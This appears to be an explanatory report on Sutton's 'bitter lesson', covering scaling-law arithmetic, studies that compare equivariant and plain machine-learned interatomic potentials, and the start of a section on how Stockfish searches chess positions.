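# When specialised AI systems beat general ones at today's compute: the short-run exceptions to the bitter lesson

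## What the bitter lesson says about the short run and the long run

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI) research, methods that assume little about a problem and improve mainly by using more computation eventually beat methods that have researchers' own knowledge built in. The name comes from a short web essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He later shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from rewards.

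In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concedes that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", though most readers cite the essay for its prediction about the long run. The concession matters to anyone who has to build something with the compute available now. Compute means the arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. This report compares general methods, which assume little and improve mainly with more computation and data, with specialised systems, whose architecture, inputs or procedure someone designed for one kind of problem.

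### Sutton's argument

Sutton attributes this pattern to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats the trend as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Because computation gets only a little cheaper during a typical research project, researchers work as if their computing power were constant. Under that assumption, adding domain knowledge is one of the few ways to improve results, so they add it. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can make use of it gain the advantage.

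Sutton knows of two kinds of method that seem able to use more and more computation without limit. Search examines many possible courses of action and compares where they lead, while learning adjusts a system's internal numbers using data or experience. His evidence comes from four fields. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and about twenty years later search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

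Sutton draws four observations from these histories. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher. In the long run it plateaus and even inhibits progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. Sutton thinks knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle. In practice, he argues, working on one leaves less time for the other, people become attached to their approach, and the built-in knowledge complicates a method until it can no longer make good use of extra computation.

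The essay contains no measurements, so it doesn't give the size or duration of the specialised methods' early advantage. It discusses four fields in which general methods had already won by 2019. These examples show that general methods sometimes overtake specialised ones, but not how often or how soon.

### What to research and what to build

Sutton addresses researchers who are choosing a direction for decades. An engineer who must deliver a working system next year has a fixed budget, fixed data and a deadline, and Sutton expects human knowledge to help in exactly that situation. Sutton and the engineer can therefore give opposite advice without disagreeing about any fact. In rough notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the claim that general methods "ultimately" win could mean in five years, in twenty or in a hundred. He guessed, admittedly without evidence,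 that the self-taught programs of the late 2010s would have lost badly to the 1997 chess champion on the computers of 1997. A defender of Sutton can accept all of this, since the essay gives no dates, but must then also accept that the essay cannot settle what to build.

The engineer's budget also has two parts. Training compute is used once, to produce the model, and inference compute is used every time the trained model answers a query. The *future of ai* chapter of Deep Learning with Python describes these phases as strictly separate in most current systems, with the model's parameters frozen after training. Suppose one system uses 1,000 units of compute to train and 1 unit per query, and another uses 100 to train and 10 per query. The second system uses less compute in total until the 100th query, when the totals are equal, and more after that.

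Foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks, change this calculation. Training one takes an enormous amount of compute, but that compute is spread over thousands of uses, so a specialised system that needs its own training run may have to compete with a general model that someone else has already trained. However, the foundation model is usually large and uses a lot of compute per query. Distillation can reduce this by training one model, usually smaller, on the outputs of another, which takes some extra training compute but saves inference compute. A distilled model can be small, fast and confined to one task, and still get much of its skill from a general model. Whether its success counts in favour of specialisation depends on whether one includes the compute used to train the general model.

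### Generality is a matter of degree

Every learning system needs assumptions, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. A system's inductive bias is the set of assumptions, built in before it sees data, that make it favour some rules over others. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the less data there is and the more complex the problem, the stronger this bias has to be for training to succeed.

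The word "general" is relative. Convolutional neural networks, the standard tool for images in the 2010s, slide the same small filters over every part of a picture. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Sutton counts these networks as general because they keep "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances" and discard the older hand-made features. About a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counted them as specialised in *A Better Lesson*, because people had designed them to handle objects that can appear anywhere in the frame. He wrote that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this for itself.

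Researchers soon tried it. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets every patch draw on every other, with no built-in preference for neighbours. It reached the best results of its time once they had trained it on more than 300 million images. Nottingham's *the bitter lesson six years on* takes this as proof that scale can supply what designers used to build in. Both men had a point, because doing without the built-in preference took a very large number of images, and within two years someone had enough of them. The transformer, the architecture behind this system and today's language models, has biases of its own, such as dividing its input into discrete pieces and applying the same weights to each. It is more general than a convolutional network, roughly as a convolutional network was more general than an edge detector.

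### The early replies

Brooks's wider complaint was that deep learning still relies on human ingenuity, but that this effort is no longer counted. People now put it into designing network architectures and training procedures, and into collecting and labelling data. He cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. A human driver knows that stop signs are red, but the network lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under changing light. Engineers could build in a stage for this or label enough images to teach it, and Brooks sees both equally as ways of building in human knowledge. He also counts electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and chips were improving more slowly than before. His alternative lesson is to compare solutions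 by their total cost.

Sutton has since answered the point about ingenuity. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (August 2026), he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. He warns against spending effort on the content of one domain. A better training procedure helps with every problem, while a colour-constancy stage helps only with colour. The objection about labels is harder to answer, and Sutton nearly concedes it in his later remarks on language models. An engineer can also count power and wages in the total cost without contradicting anything in the essay.

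Max Welling, a machine-learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, published a reply to Sutton in April 2019 that treated data, rather than compute, as the deciding factor. Welling had a stake in the argument because he develops networks with built-in symmetries, which he discussed in TWIML AI's *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*. He argued that the rules of a board game act as a perfect simulator, so a program can use compute to generate as much data as it needs. Most problems have no such simulator. A model can learn from the examples alone when they are plentiful, but it needs human assumptions when they are scarce. The best defence of Sutton is that scarcity depends partly on method, since a foundation model can apply what it learned from abundant data to a task with little data, though this works only to the extent that the two kinds of data are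 similar.

Nielsen questions the history Sutton cites. He calls Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a hybrid, because it examined roughly 200 million positions per second but judged them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. Nielsen grants that later programs dropped these features, which Sutton's supporters can cite in reply. He adds that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that human insight has brought more progress in factoring large integers than faster hardware has. He anticipates the objection that these are not AI problems, and thinks it defines AI as whatever human understanding handles badly, which makes the lesson true by definition.

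The most direct conflict concerns physics. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on networks that predict the forces between atoms, contrasts Sutton's essay with a response called "The Bittersweet Lesson", according to which inductive biases remain essential in physical domains because symmetries, conservation laws and locality are truths about the world rather than rules of thumb. Nielsen quotes two researchers who make similar points. The physicist Kyle Cranmer reported that some problems in lattice field theory are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the network enforces the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of Google DeepMind thought the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

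Sutton's essay lists symmetries by name among the things designers should leave out, so a defender can't easily argue that it targeted only "how we think we think", meaning human introspection about chess or vision, and not conservation laws. A stronger defence, which can be tested quantitatively, is that even a true law can require slow or awkward computations, and a plain network with enough data may learn the law closely enough for practical purposes.

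### Whether large language models fit the lesson

Sutton disagrees with the many people who see the success of large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that such models are clearly a way of using massive computation but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the lesson that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose. Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and then add experience, and said that models had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by training towards the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that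 starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, and that mathematics is more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves.

By August 2026, Sutton saw language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He told Sequoia Capital that they allowed enormous scaling, but that the supply of human text is finite and eventually holds them back. He called synthetic data, which is text or simulations that programs generate for training, "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at a new company called Oak Lab, added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Oak Lab wants an agent that never stops learning and runs on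 about 20 watts. Brooks had earlier cited the same figure against Sutton.

The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data ...* reports mixed evidence on synthetic data. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when the two accumulate together. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. He predicts that experience-based systems will displace language models, but this has not happened so far.

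ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that scaling has deepened the dependence on human knowledge, because people have to write text, whereas in games simulation can generate the data. Developers even select training text to raise scores on particular benchmarks, which looks much like the old practice of writing patterns by hand. A fair reply is that hardly anyone wrote ordinary training text to help a machine with a given task, and the model learns for itself what is useful in it. In a comparison at equal compute, a language model therefore counts as general unless its developers chose the training data for the task being tested.

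Sutton described the bitter lesson to Patel as "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not hold for the next 70 years.

### What specialisation does to a scaling curve

Researchers describe how a method improves with a scaling law, a formula fitted to measured results. A common form is

L(C) = E + F·C^(−γ)

where L is the error and C is the compute. E is the floor, the error that would remain however much compute one spent. F sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast it comes down: each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−γ). A specialised design can change any of the three numbers, with very different consequences.

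Suppose first that the specialised design lowers only F. An engineer building a reader for handwritten digits might straighten and centre every digit before passing it to the network. The network no longer has to learn to ignore slant and position, but it still improves at the same rate as a plain one. To reach the same error, the plain network needs (F_general / F_specialised)^(1/γ) times as much compute. This ratio, the compute multiplier, is the same at every level of error. The flatter the curve, the more compute a given reduction in F saves. If the design halves F, the multiplier is 2^4, or 16, when γ is 0.25, and 2^10, or 1,024, when γ is 0.1.

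A design that raises γ gives an advantage that grows with compute. Suppose a problem's inputs can vary in nine independent ways, three of which are rotations of the whole object, and that γ is inversely proportional to the number of ways a network has to cover. A design that ignores rotation has only six to cover, so its exponent is half as large again, say 0.3 instead of 0.2. If E and F are equal, and we measure compute in units of the amount at which the two methods have the same error, the general system needs 1,000 units to match the specialised one at 100, and a million to match it at 10,000. That is 10 times as much compute in the first case and 100 times as much in the second.

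The pattern Sutton describes appears when a design raises E. Suppose one face in ten is tilted, and a face detector is designed only for upright faces. This design makes learning easier, but the detector will miss the tilted faces however long it trains. Let its error be 0.10 + 0.5·C^(−0.5), and let a general network with no built-in assumption about tilt have error C^(−0.5).

| Compute C | Error of the specialised detector | Error of the general network |
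|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.01 |

The crossover, the compute level at which the general method overtakes the specialised one, is C = 25. With equal exponents, it is ((F_general − F_specialised) / (E_specialised − E_general))^(1/γ), so it rises as the false assumption becomes less harmful. If the assumption is exactly true, the floors are equal and there is no crossover. The general method can then outperform the specialised one only by receiving more compute. This does happen, because money and hardware tend to go to widely used methods.

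At low compute, the specialised system can be ahead in all three patterns, so a comparison at one budget is a poor guide to what will happen at ten times that budget. The amount of data also matters. OpenAI's researchers fitted a law L(D), which, as *the scaling inconsistency* explains, gives the lowest loss attainable from D data points even with unlimited compute. When data are scarce, the general method therefore also has a high floor on its loss, and a sound assumption can keep the specialised system below that floor however much compute the general method gets. This is Welling's argument expressed in terms of the formula.

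Designers can also soften an assumption so that it guides learning without excluding any solution. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives evidence that flexible models with such soft biases perform competitively on both small and large datasets. A face detector that started out expecting upright faces could keep most of its early lead and still learn to detect tilted ones. Nobody can yet tell from a design which of the three numbers it will change, so researchers have to train both kinds of system at several budgets and fit the curves. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that the field has no descriptors for comparing architectures without experiments, and that matching an architecture to a dataset is still largely trial and error.

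## Forces between atoms: networks with built-in symmetry against plain ones

Researchers have tested whether networks work better with built-in physical symmetries, particularly at predicting the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each atom.

The forces between atoms follow from quantum mechanics. Chemists usually calculate them with density functional theory (DFT), an approximation that works with the overall density of the electrons. The computation required typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms takes about eight times as much. A simulation of moving atoms also needs new forces at every step. With steps of half a femtosecond (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), simulating a tenth of a billionth of a second takes 200,000 force calculations.

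A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network trained on structures whose energies and forces have already been calculated with DFT. Given the position and chemical element of every atom in a new structure, it predicts the energy and forces orders of magnitude faster than DFT. Inference compute matters a great deal because a single simulation can query the network hundreds of thousands of times.

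### What an equivariant network does

Turning a water molecule by 90 degrees does not change its energy. The forces on its three atoms keep their strength, but their directions turn with the molecule. A network is equivariant if transforming its input always transforms its output in the matching way. For rotations, this means f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g and every input x. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same, as the energy does.

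A plain network gives no such guarantee. It receives the atoms' x, y and z coordinates, which change when the molecule turns, so it may predict a different energy for the same molecule in a new orientation. Developers usually address this with data augmentation. They add randomly rotated copies of the training examples, with the forces rotated to match, and the network gradually learns to treat them alike.

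An equivariant network doesn't need this practice, because its layers can perform only operations that respect rotation. Suppose a layer turns one arrow into another. A plain layer has nine weights, one for each pairing of an input coordinate with an output coordinate. If the output arrow must rotate and reflect with the input arrow, the layer can only stretch, shrink or reverse the arrow. That leaves it with one weight, which it applies to all three coordinates. An equivariant network therefore has fewer weights to learn but does more arithmetic with each.

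Many equivariant networks also carry quantities that describe finer variation with direction. Researchers rank these by angular order. A plain number has order 0, an arrow has order 1, and a quantity of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components. Combining these quantities takes an operation called a tensor product. According to *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), the computation needed for the simplest form of this operation grows as the sixth power of the highest order, so going from order 2 to order 4 multiplies it by 64. Faster versions exist, but designers still rarely go beyond order 4.

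### A steady advantage with colliding objects

By 2024, some developers had concluded that equivariance was no longer worth this trouble. AlphaFold 3, a program for predicting protein structures, no longer used it. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) was the first controlled test of that conclusion over a wide range of compute budgets.

The experiment used solid objects that fall and collide instead of atoms, because a physics simulator can generate as many examples as needed. Each network takes the positions of the triangles that make up each object's surface at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. The experiment compared a standard transformer with an equivariant transformer designed to resemble it as closely as possible. Even the standard one had some built-in assumptions, since both networks ignored the order of the triangles and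 forced each object to move as a rigid whole. In training, the equivariant network used about 61 operations per weight for each triangle, against 6 for the standard one, so at equal compute it had to be smaller or train for less time.

The equivariant network still had roughly half the loss of the plain transformer at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs. The fitted exponents were 0.268 for the plain network and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with margins of error that overlap almost entirely. In the scaling formula, built-in symmetry therefore lowered F and left γ about the same. On the fitted curves, the plain network needs about 12 times as much compute to match the equivariant network's loss at 10^18 FLOPs. Taken literally, the central estimates imply that the plain network would overtake the equivariant one near 10^27 FLOPs. That is eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run,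 and the margins of error also allow for the plain network never overtaking it.

Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute budget at 10^18 FLOPs and found that the equivariant network's lead grew as they reduced the number of distinct examples. Augmenting the data with rotated copies made the plain transformer just as data-efficient, provided that it went through the data thousands of times. When data was plentiful and each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network stayed ahead by using compute more efficiently.

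Brehmer and colleagues measured compute in theoretical operations, but two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Equivariant layers consist of many small operations that graphics processors (GPUs) run inefficiently. For someone paying by the hour, a tenfold slowdown would cancel nearly all of a twelvefold advantage.

### Steeper curves for molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, studied forces between atoms and found a larger effect. They trained on 34 million structures of neutral molecules from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a public collection of DFT results, using each structure once. All four of their architectures use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours within a set distance. The architectures differ in what the messages contain.

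The plain network uses raw differences between coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry. EGNN carries vectors. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, which don't change under rotation. eSEN carries quantities of angular order 2 or more. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted L = F·C^(−γ) to each network, with the floor E set to zero. L is the loss, which combines the errors in energy and force, and C is the compute in PFLOPs (10^15 operations). The last two columns of this table use their fitted values to calculate the compute needed for a chosen loss, C = (F/L)^(1/γ).

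| Network | F | Exponent γ | PFLOPs for a loss of 0.2 | PFLOPs for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.928 | 0.142 | 49,000 | 6,500,000 |
| EGNN | 0.775 | 0.173 | 2,500 | 140,000 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.488 | 0.255 | 33 | 500 |
| eSEN | 0.703 | 0.403 | 23 | 130 |

At a loss of 0.2, F/L is 4.64 for the plain network, and raising that to the power 1/0.142 gives about 49,000. For eSEN, F/L is 3.515 and the power is 1/0.403, which gives about 23. The compute multiplier is therefore about 2,200. At a loss of 0.1 it rises to about 52,000, as expected when a design raises γ. The ranking of the specialised designs also depends on the compute budget. Below roughly 12 PFLOPs, GemNet-OC has a lower fitted loss than eSEN.

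The plain network's figures are extrapolations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh enlarged each network only until it filled the memory of one 40-gigabyte GPU. A plain network that used 49,000 PFLOPs in a single pass through their data would need about nine billion weights, far more than such a GPU can train. Their second fitting method gives about 38,000 PFLOPs, so the result depends little on the choice of method. But it assumes that the straight line continues, which nobody has checked for this network.

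They also plotted loss against GPU-hours on identical hardware. The slopes again steepened from the plain network to the high-order one, so slow equivariant operations did not cancel the advantage here.

A simpler alternative is to keep the plain architecture and penalise it for breaking the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network made slightly better use of its data, but its compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. It also needed about six times as much compute to reach the same loss, because it had to process six versions of each molecule. In another experiment, they kept only 1% of the data and repeated it 100 times. The plain network overfitted, meaning that it fitted those examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Adding rotated copies fixed this and returned its curve to the original slope, but eSEN's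 lead continued to grow.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers should not leave a network to discover symmetries by itself, especially at large scale. Judging by their own results, though, symmetry appears to be only part of the explanation. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet eSEN's exponent γ is more than twice EGNN's. Going from a network without built-in symmetry to EGNN raises γ only from 0.142 to 0.173. Most of the gain comes between EGNN and the later networks, whose messages carry more detailed information about angles. Raising the maximum order inside eSEN from 2 to 4 improved its exponent further.

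Theory also suggests that a network without built-in symmetry might recover much of the difference if it could pick up detailed angular information. If γ were inversely proportional to the number of ways the input can vary, accounting for rotation would remove only three of a 30-atom molecule's 90 coordinates and raise γ by about 3%, but γ nearly tripled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note this mismatch and call for a theory to explain it.

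### Plain networks that learn the symmetry

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, tried almost the opposite design. They took the architecture of LLaMA 2, a language model, and removed the part that records word order. The inputs included atomic coordinates but no information about which atoms were neighbours. The transformer first learned to predict positions, forces and energies as a sequence of discrete symbols, much as a language model predicts text. It then learned to output exact energies and forces. Both stages of training used rotated copies of the atomic structures.

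This transformer has one billion weights, and the small eSEN it was compared with has six million. Both trained on the same four million OMol25 structures with roughly the same compute, about 10^20 FLOPs. The transformer's average energy error was lower, at 118 meV against 130 (an meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy used at the atomic scale), but its force error was about 40% higher, at 18.4 meV per ångström against 13.0. The transformer was faster despite having more than 150 times as many weights, taking 17 milliseconds against 26 for a system of 100 atoms. Current chips and software suit a transformer's large, regular multiplications much better than eSEN's sparse operations.

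The transformer had learned a good deal of physics. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost perfectly, with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is exact. In the early layers, attention from one atom to another fell off roughly as the inverse square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do. It became weak at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers of specialised networks usually set the cutoff by hand.

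This is good evidence that a general architecture can learn the structure without having it built in. It is less conclusive about which network is better, because the specialised one was more accurate on forces, which matter more than energy in most simulations. The specialised network was also the small version of eSEN, with six million weights. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that model and dataset should grow together, so a network that size may not be the best use of 10^20 FLOPs.

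Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, taught symmetry to a transformer more directly. They trained a small helper network to take a rotation and the main network's internal description of a molecule, and predict the description that the rotated molecule would produce. Training adjusts both networks so that rotating a molecule changes its internal description in a regular way. With one million training structures, this method, TransIP, reached a force error of 255 meV per ångström, against 600 for the same transformer with ordinary augmentation.

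After much longer training on four million structures, the largest TransIP had a force error of 14.7, close to the small eSEN's 13.0 but more than twice the medium eSEN's 6.8. It processed about 25,000 atoms per second, compared with 15,000 for the small eSEN. For these longer runs, Elhag and colleagues also gave the transformer hand-encoded distances between atoms. Distances don't change under rotation, so this restored some of the specialised design.

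A difference in method may explain why Elhag and colleagues' result seems to contradict the failure of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's penalty. TransIP shapes the model's internal description, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh penalised the final predictions. Elhag and colleagues also did not fit a comparable compute exponent. Their augmented baseline had probably not trained for long enough, because it became worse as it grew, whereas Kreiman and colleagues scaled an augmented transformer smoothly to a billion weights.

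### Which symmetries a network can learn

The best results without built-in rotational symmetry come from a network that keeps most of the other assumptions. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) scaled up this network, the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. PET builds in locality, so that only nearby atoms interact directly, and it ignores both the numbering of the atoms and the position of the whole structure in space. It learns rotational symmetry from the training data.

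Bigi and colleagues justify this choice by estimating how many altered copies of a structure a network would need in order to learn each symmetry. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström.

- Mirror inversion needs two versions of each structure.
- Rotation needs about 20,000, which is feasible because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.
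- Shifting a repeating crystal cell 10 ångströms wide needs about a million.
- Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms needs 30 factorial, or about 10^32.

The estimate explains why nearly everyone builds in symmetry under renumbering of the atoms, while researchers disagree about building in rotational symmetry. But it is too pessimistic in at least one case. Kreiman and colleagues gave their transformer an arbitrary numbering of the atoms, and after training, shuffling the numbers changed its predicted energies by less than 5 meV on average. Networks evidently generalise from a few orderings to the rest, so counting copies gives an upper limit on how hard a symmetry is to learn.

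On SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and peptides, a version of PET with 190 million weights had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. It made three times as many passes through the data, because it had to learn the symmetry as well as the chemistry. But each pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues estimate from the networks' running speeds that the two took about the same compute to train.

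Approximate symmetry can still cause problems. Titanium has a crystal form in which the forces cancel exactly by symmetry, although the form is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant network keeps the crystal in that form, while PET's tiny errors cause it to change into a different structure. This arguably helps by exposing the instability, but software that sorts crystals by their symmetry may classify the result wrongly. When Bigi and colleagues let about 257,000 crystals settle into their preferred shapes, 70% kept their original symmetry under the standard tolerance and 88% under a looser one. Users can also average the predictions over many rotations, which takes extra inference compute, or remove the part of the forces that breaks a known symmetry.

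Built-in symmetry can also limit what a network learns on some tasks. Abbott and colleagues fitted MACE, a widely used equivariant network, to quantities in gold crystals that vary with direction up to order 6. When the network's features stopped at a lower order, it either could not fit the data or often did no better on new structures than predicting zero. Rotational symmetry is exact, but the cut-off in angular order is a designer's compromise, and it raises the floor E in the scaling formula. Networks with a high enough order did succeed, but the compute they needed rose steeply. PET has no such cut-off. Abbott and colleagues trained it to predict magnetic-resonance signals and electron densities, among other properties, and it matched or beat published reference models while using less inference compute. Its remaining symmetry errors shrank as the network grew.

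### Why the studies disagree

Extending Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves to 10^20 FLOPs gives the plain network about 27 times the loss of eSEN. At about that budget, Kreiman and colleagues found that a plain network had 1.4 times eSEN's force error and a slightly lower energy error. The two studies used different subsets of OMol25 and different error measures, but that can hardly explain such a large gap between their results.

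The choice of baseline explains much of the gap. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a plain message-passing network because training ordinary transformers became unstable as they scaled them up. The network's messages involve two atoms at a time, so it builds up information about angles slowly, whereas a transformer lets every atom draw on all the others at once. The exponent of 0.142 therefore describes one plain architecture and may be much too low for another.

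Pretraining matters too. Kreiman and colleagues got their transformer to work with a first stage in which it learned to predict symbols, but they still had to restart the second stage at a lower learning rate when it became unstable. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did no pretraining. They note that their results are not directly comparable with those for Orb, a family of non-equivariant potentials pretrained to remove random noise from atomic structures.

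The scale of the experiments probably affected the specialised model's results as well. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured eSEN while it was improving quickly on fresh data. Kreiman and colleagues compared against a small, fixed eSEN that had gone through four million structures many times, by which point its improvement had probably levelled off. Neither study compared a large eSEN with a large transformer when each had 10^20 FLOPs and its best training procedure. That experiment would do most to settle the question.

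The choice of measure can also reverse a result. According to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, equivariance often loses its efficiency advantage once one corrects for the extra weights it adds. Brehmer and colleagues counted operations and found a clear advantage for equivariance, even though their equivariant network did ten times as much arithmetic per weight. Kreiman's transformer beats the small eSEN on running time, despite having 150 times as many weights. For an engineer, the relevant measures are time and money on the available hardware. These favour plain networks more than operation counts do, because chip makers design their products for plain networks.

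### Accuracy and speed in 2026

The two kinds of network are about equal on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick out stable crystals. In the comparison that Bigi and colleagues published in June 2026, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925 on the main measure, F1, which combines the share of stable crystals a model finds with the share of its picks that are stable. PET was clearly better at predicting how crystals vibrate. These scores include averaging over rotations, which made little difference except to the predicted shapes of the crystals. PET had 730 million weights, but *Six Open Questions* points to Nequix, an equivariant network with about 700,000, which rivals much larger models on the same benchmark.

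For molecules, specialised networks still predict forces most accurately. On the OMol25 test that Elhag and colleagues used, the medium eSEN had an error of 6.8 meV per ångström and GemNet-OC had 9.0, both well below the errors of TransIP and Kreiman's transformer. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, November 2026), a review, reports that the most accurate general-purpose potentials are all graph networks, which connect each atom to its neighbours. PET and eSEN both belong to this group. The assumption that atoms interact mainly with their neighbours therefore has better support than the case for building in rotational symmetry.

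Specialisation has its largest lead in speed. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a family of small equivariant networks called DPA4C. Fixed formulas handle all the directions, so the functions the network learns for pairs of atoms depend only on the two elements and the distance between the atoms. After training, Li and colleagues replace these functions with lookup tables. A transformer that mixes all the coordinates together can't be sped up this way.

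DPA4C was compared with other potentials on OMat24, a large collection of DFT results for inorganic materials. DPA4-Pro is a larger equivariant network from the same line of work, and NEP89 was the fastest general-purpose potential before DPA4C.

| Potential | Force error (meV per ångström) | Atoms per second on one GPU | Training time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA4-Pro | 42.7 | 1,360 | 2,245 |
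| MACE, medium | 78.4 | 11,500 | not available |
| DPA4C-Plus | 98.6 | 2.2 million | 35 |
| DPA4C-Nano | 140.1 | 16.5 million | 7 |
| NEP89 | 269.9 | 8.6 million | not available |

The table contains no network that learns rotation from data, and its speeds are only roughly comparable because the potentials ran in different simulation software. Still, DPA4C-Nano, which has about 30,000 weights, handles roughly 12,000 times as many atoms per second as DPA4-Pro, though its force error is about three times as large. In tests on diamond and copper, it also ran 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as MEAM, a traditional potential that uses a hand-written formula. Li and colleagues simulated two billion atoms on 1,024 older GPUs.

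This speed comes with a greater loss of accuracy on molecules. On OMol25, the best DPA4C had about seven times the force error of a small eSEN. Lysogorskiy and colleagues note that developers can also get fast models for specific applications by distilling a general-purpose potential. The small network, which has symmetry built in, then runs the simulation using chemistry learned from the large one.

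## Chess engines: a small network with fast search against large networks and language models

Chess programmers also make fast networks by training small ones on the outputs of a large one. The strongest engine, Stockfish, examines hundreds of millions of positions per second with a network that needs very little arithmetic. Chess games have a time limit and a clear result, so they are a good test of whether it is better to use the available computation for a larger network or for looking further ahead.

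Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. Ratings earned against different groups of opponents are only roughly comparable.

### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and assumes each side will choose its best move. A full search would be far too large. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are already 729 million sequences of six moves, three by each player.

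Alpha-beta pruning skips most of the 729 million final positions without changing the result. Suppose the engine has found that White's first candidate move leads to an equal position against the best reply. It then looks at a second candidate and finds a reply that wins a knight for Black. It can drop the second candidate without checking Black's other replies, because a better reply would only make the move worse for White. The engine keeps two bounds, alpha and beta, which record the scores that White and Black can already be sure of, and it abandons any branch that falls outside them. If it always examined the best moves first, it would need to score only about 54,000 final positions.

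Good move order is therefore very valuable. Stockfish searches one move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out, and uses the results of each round to order the moves for the next. It also stores the positions it has examined. It searches unpromising moves less deeply, which lets it look much further ahead but, unlike alpha-beta pruning, can make it miss a good move.

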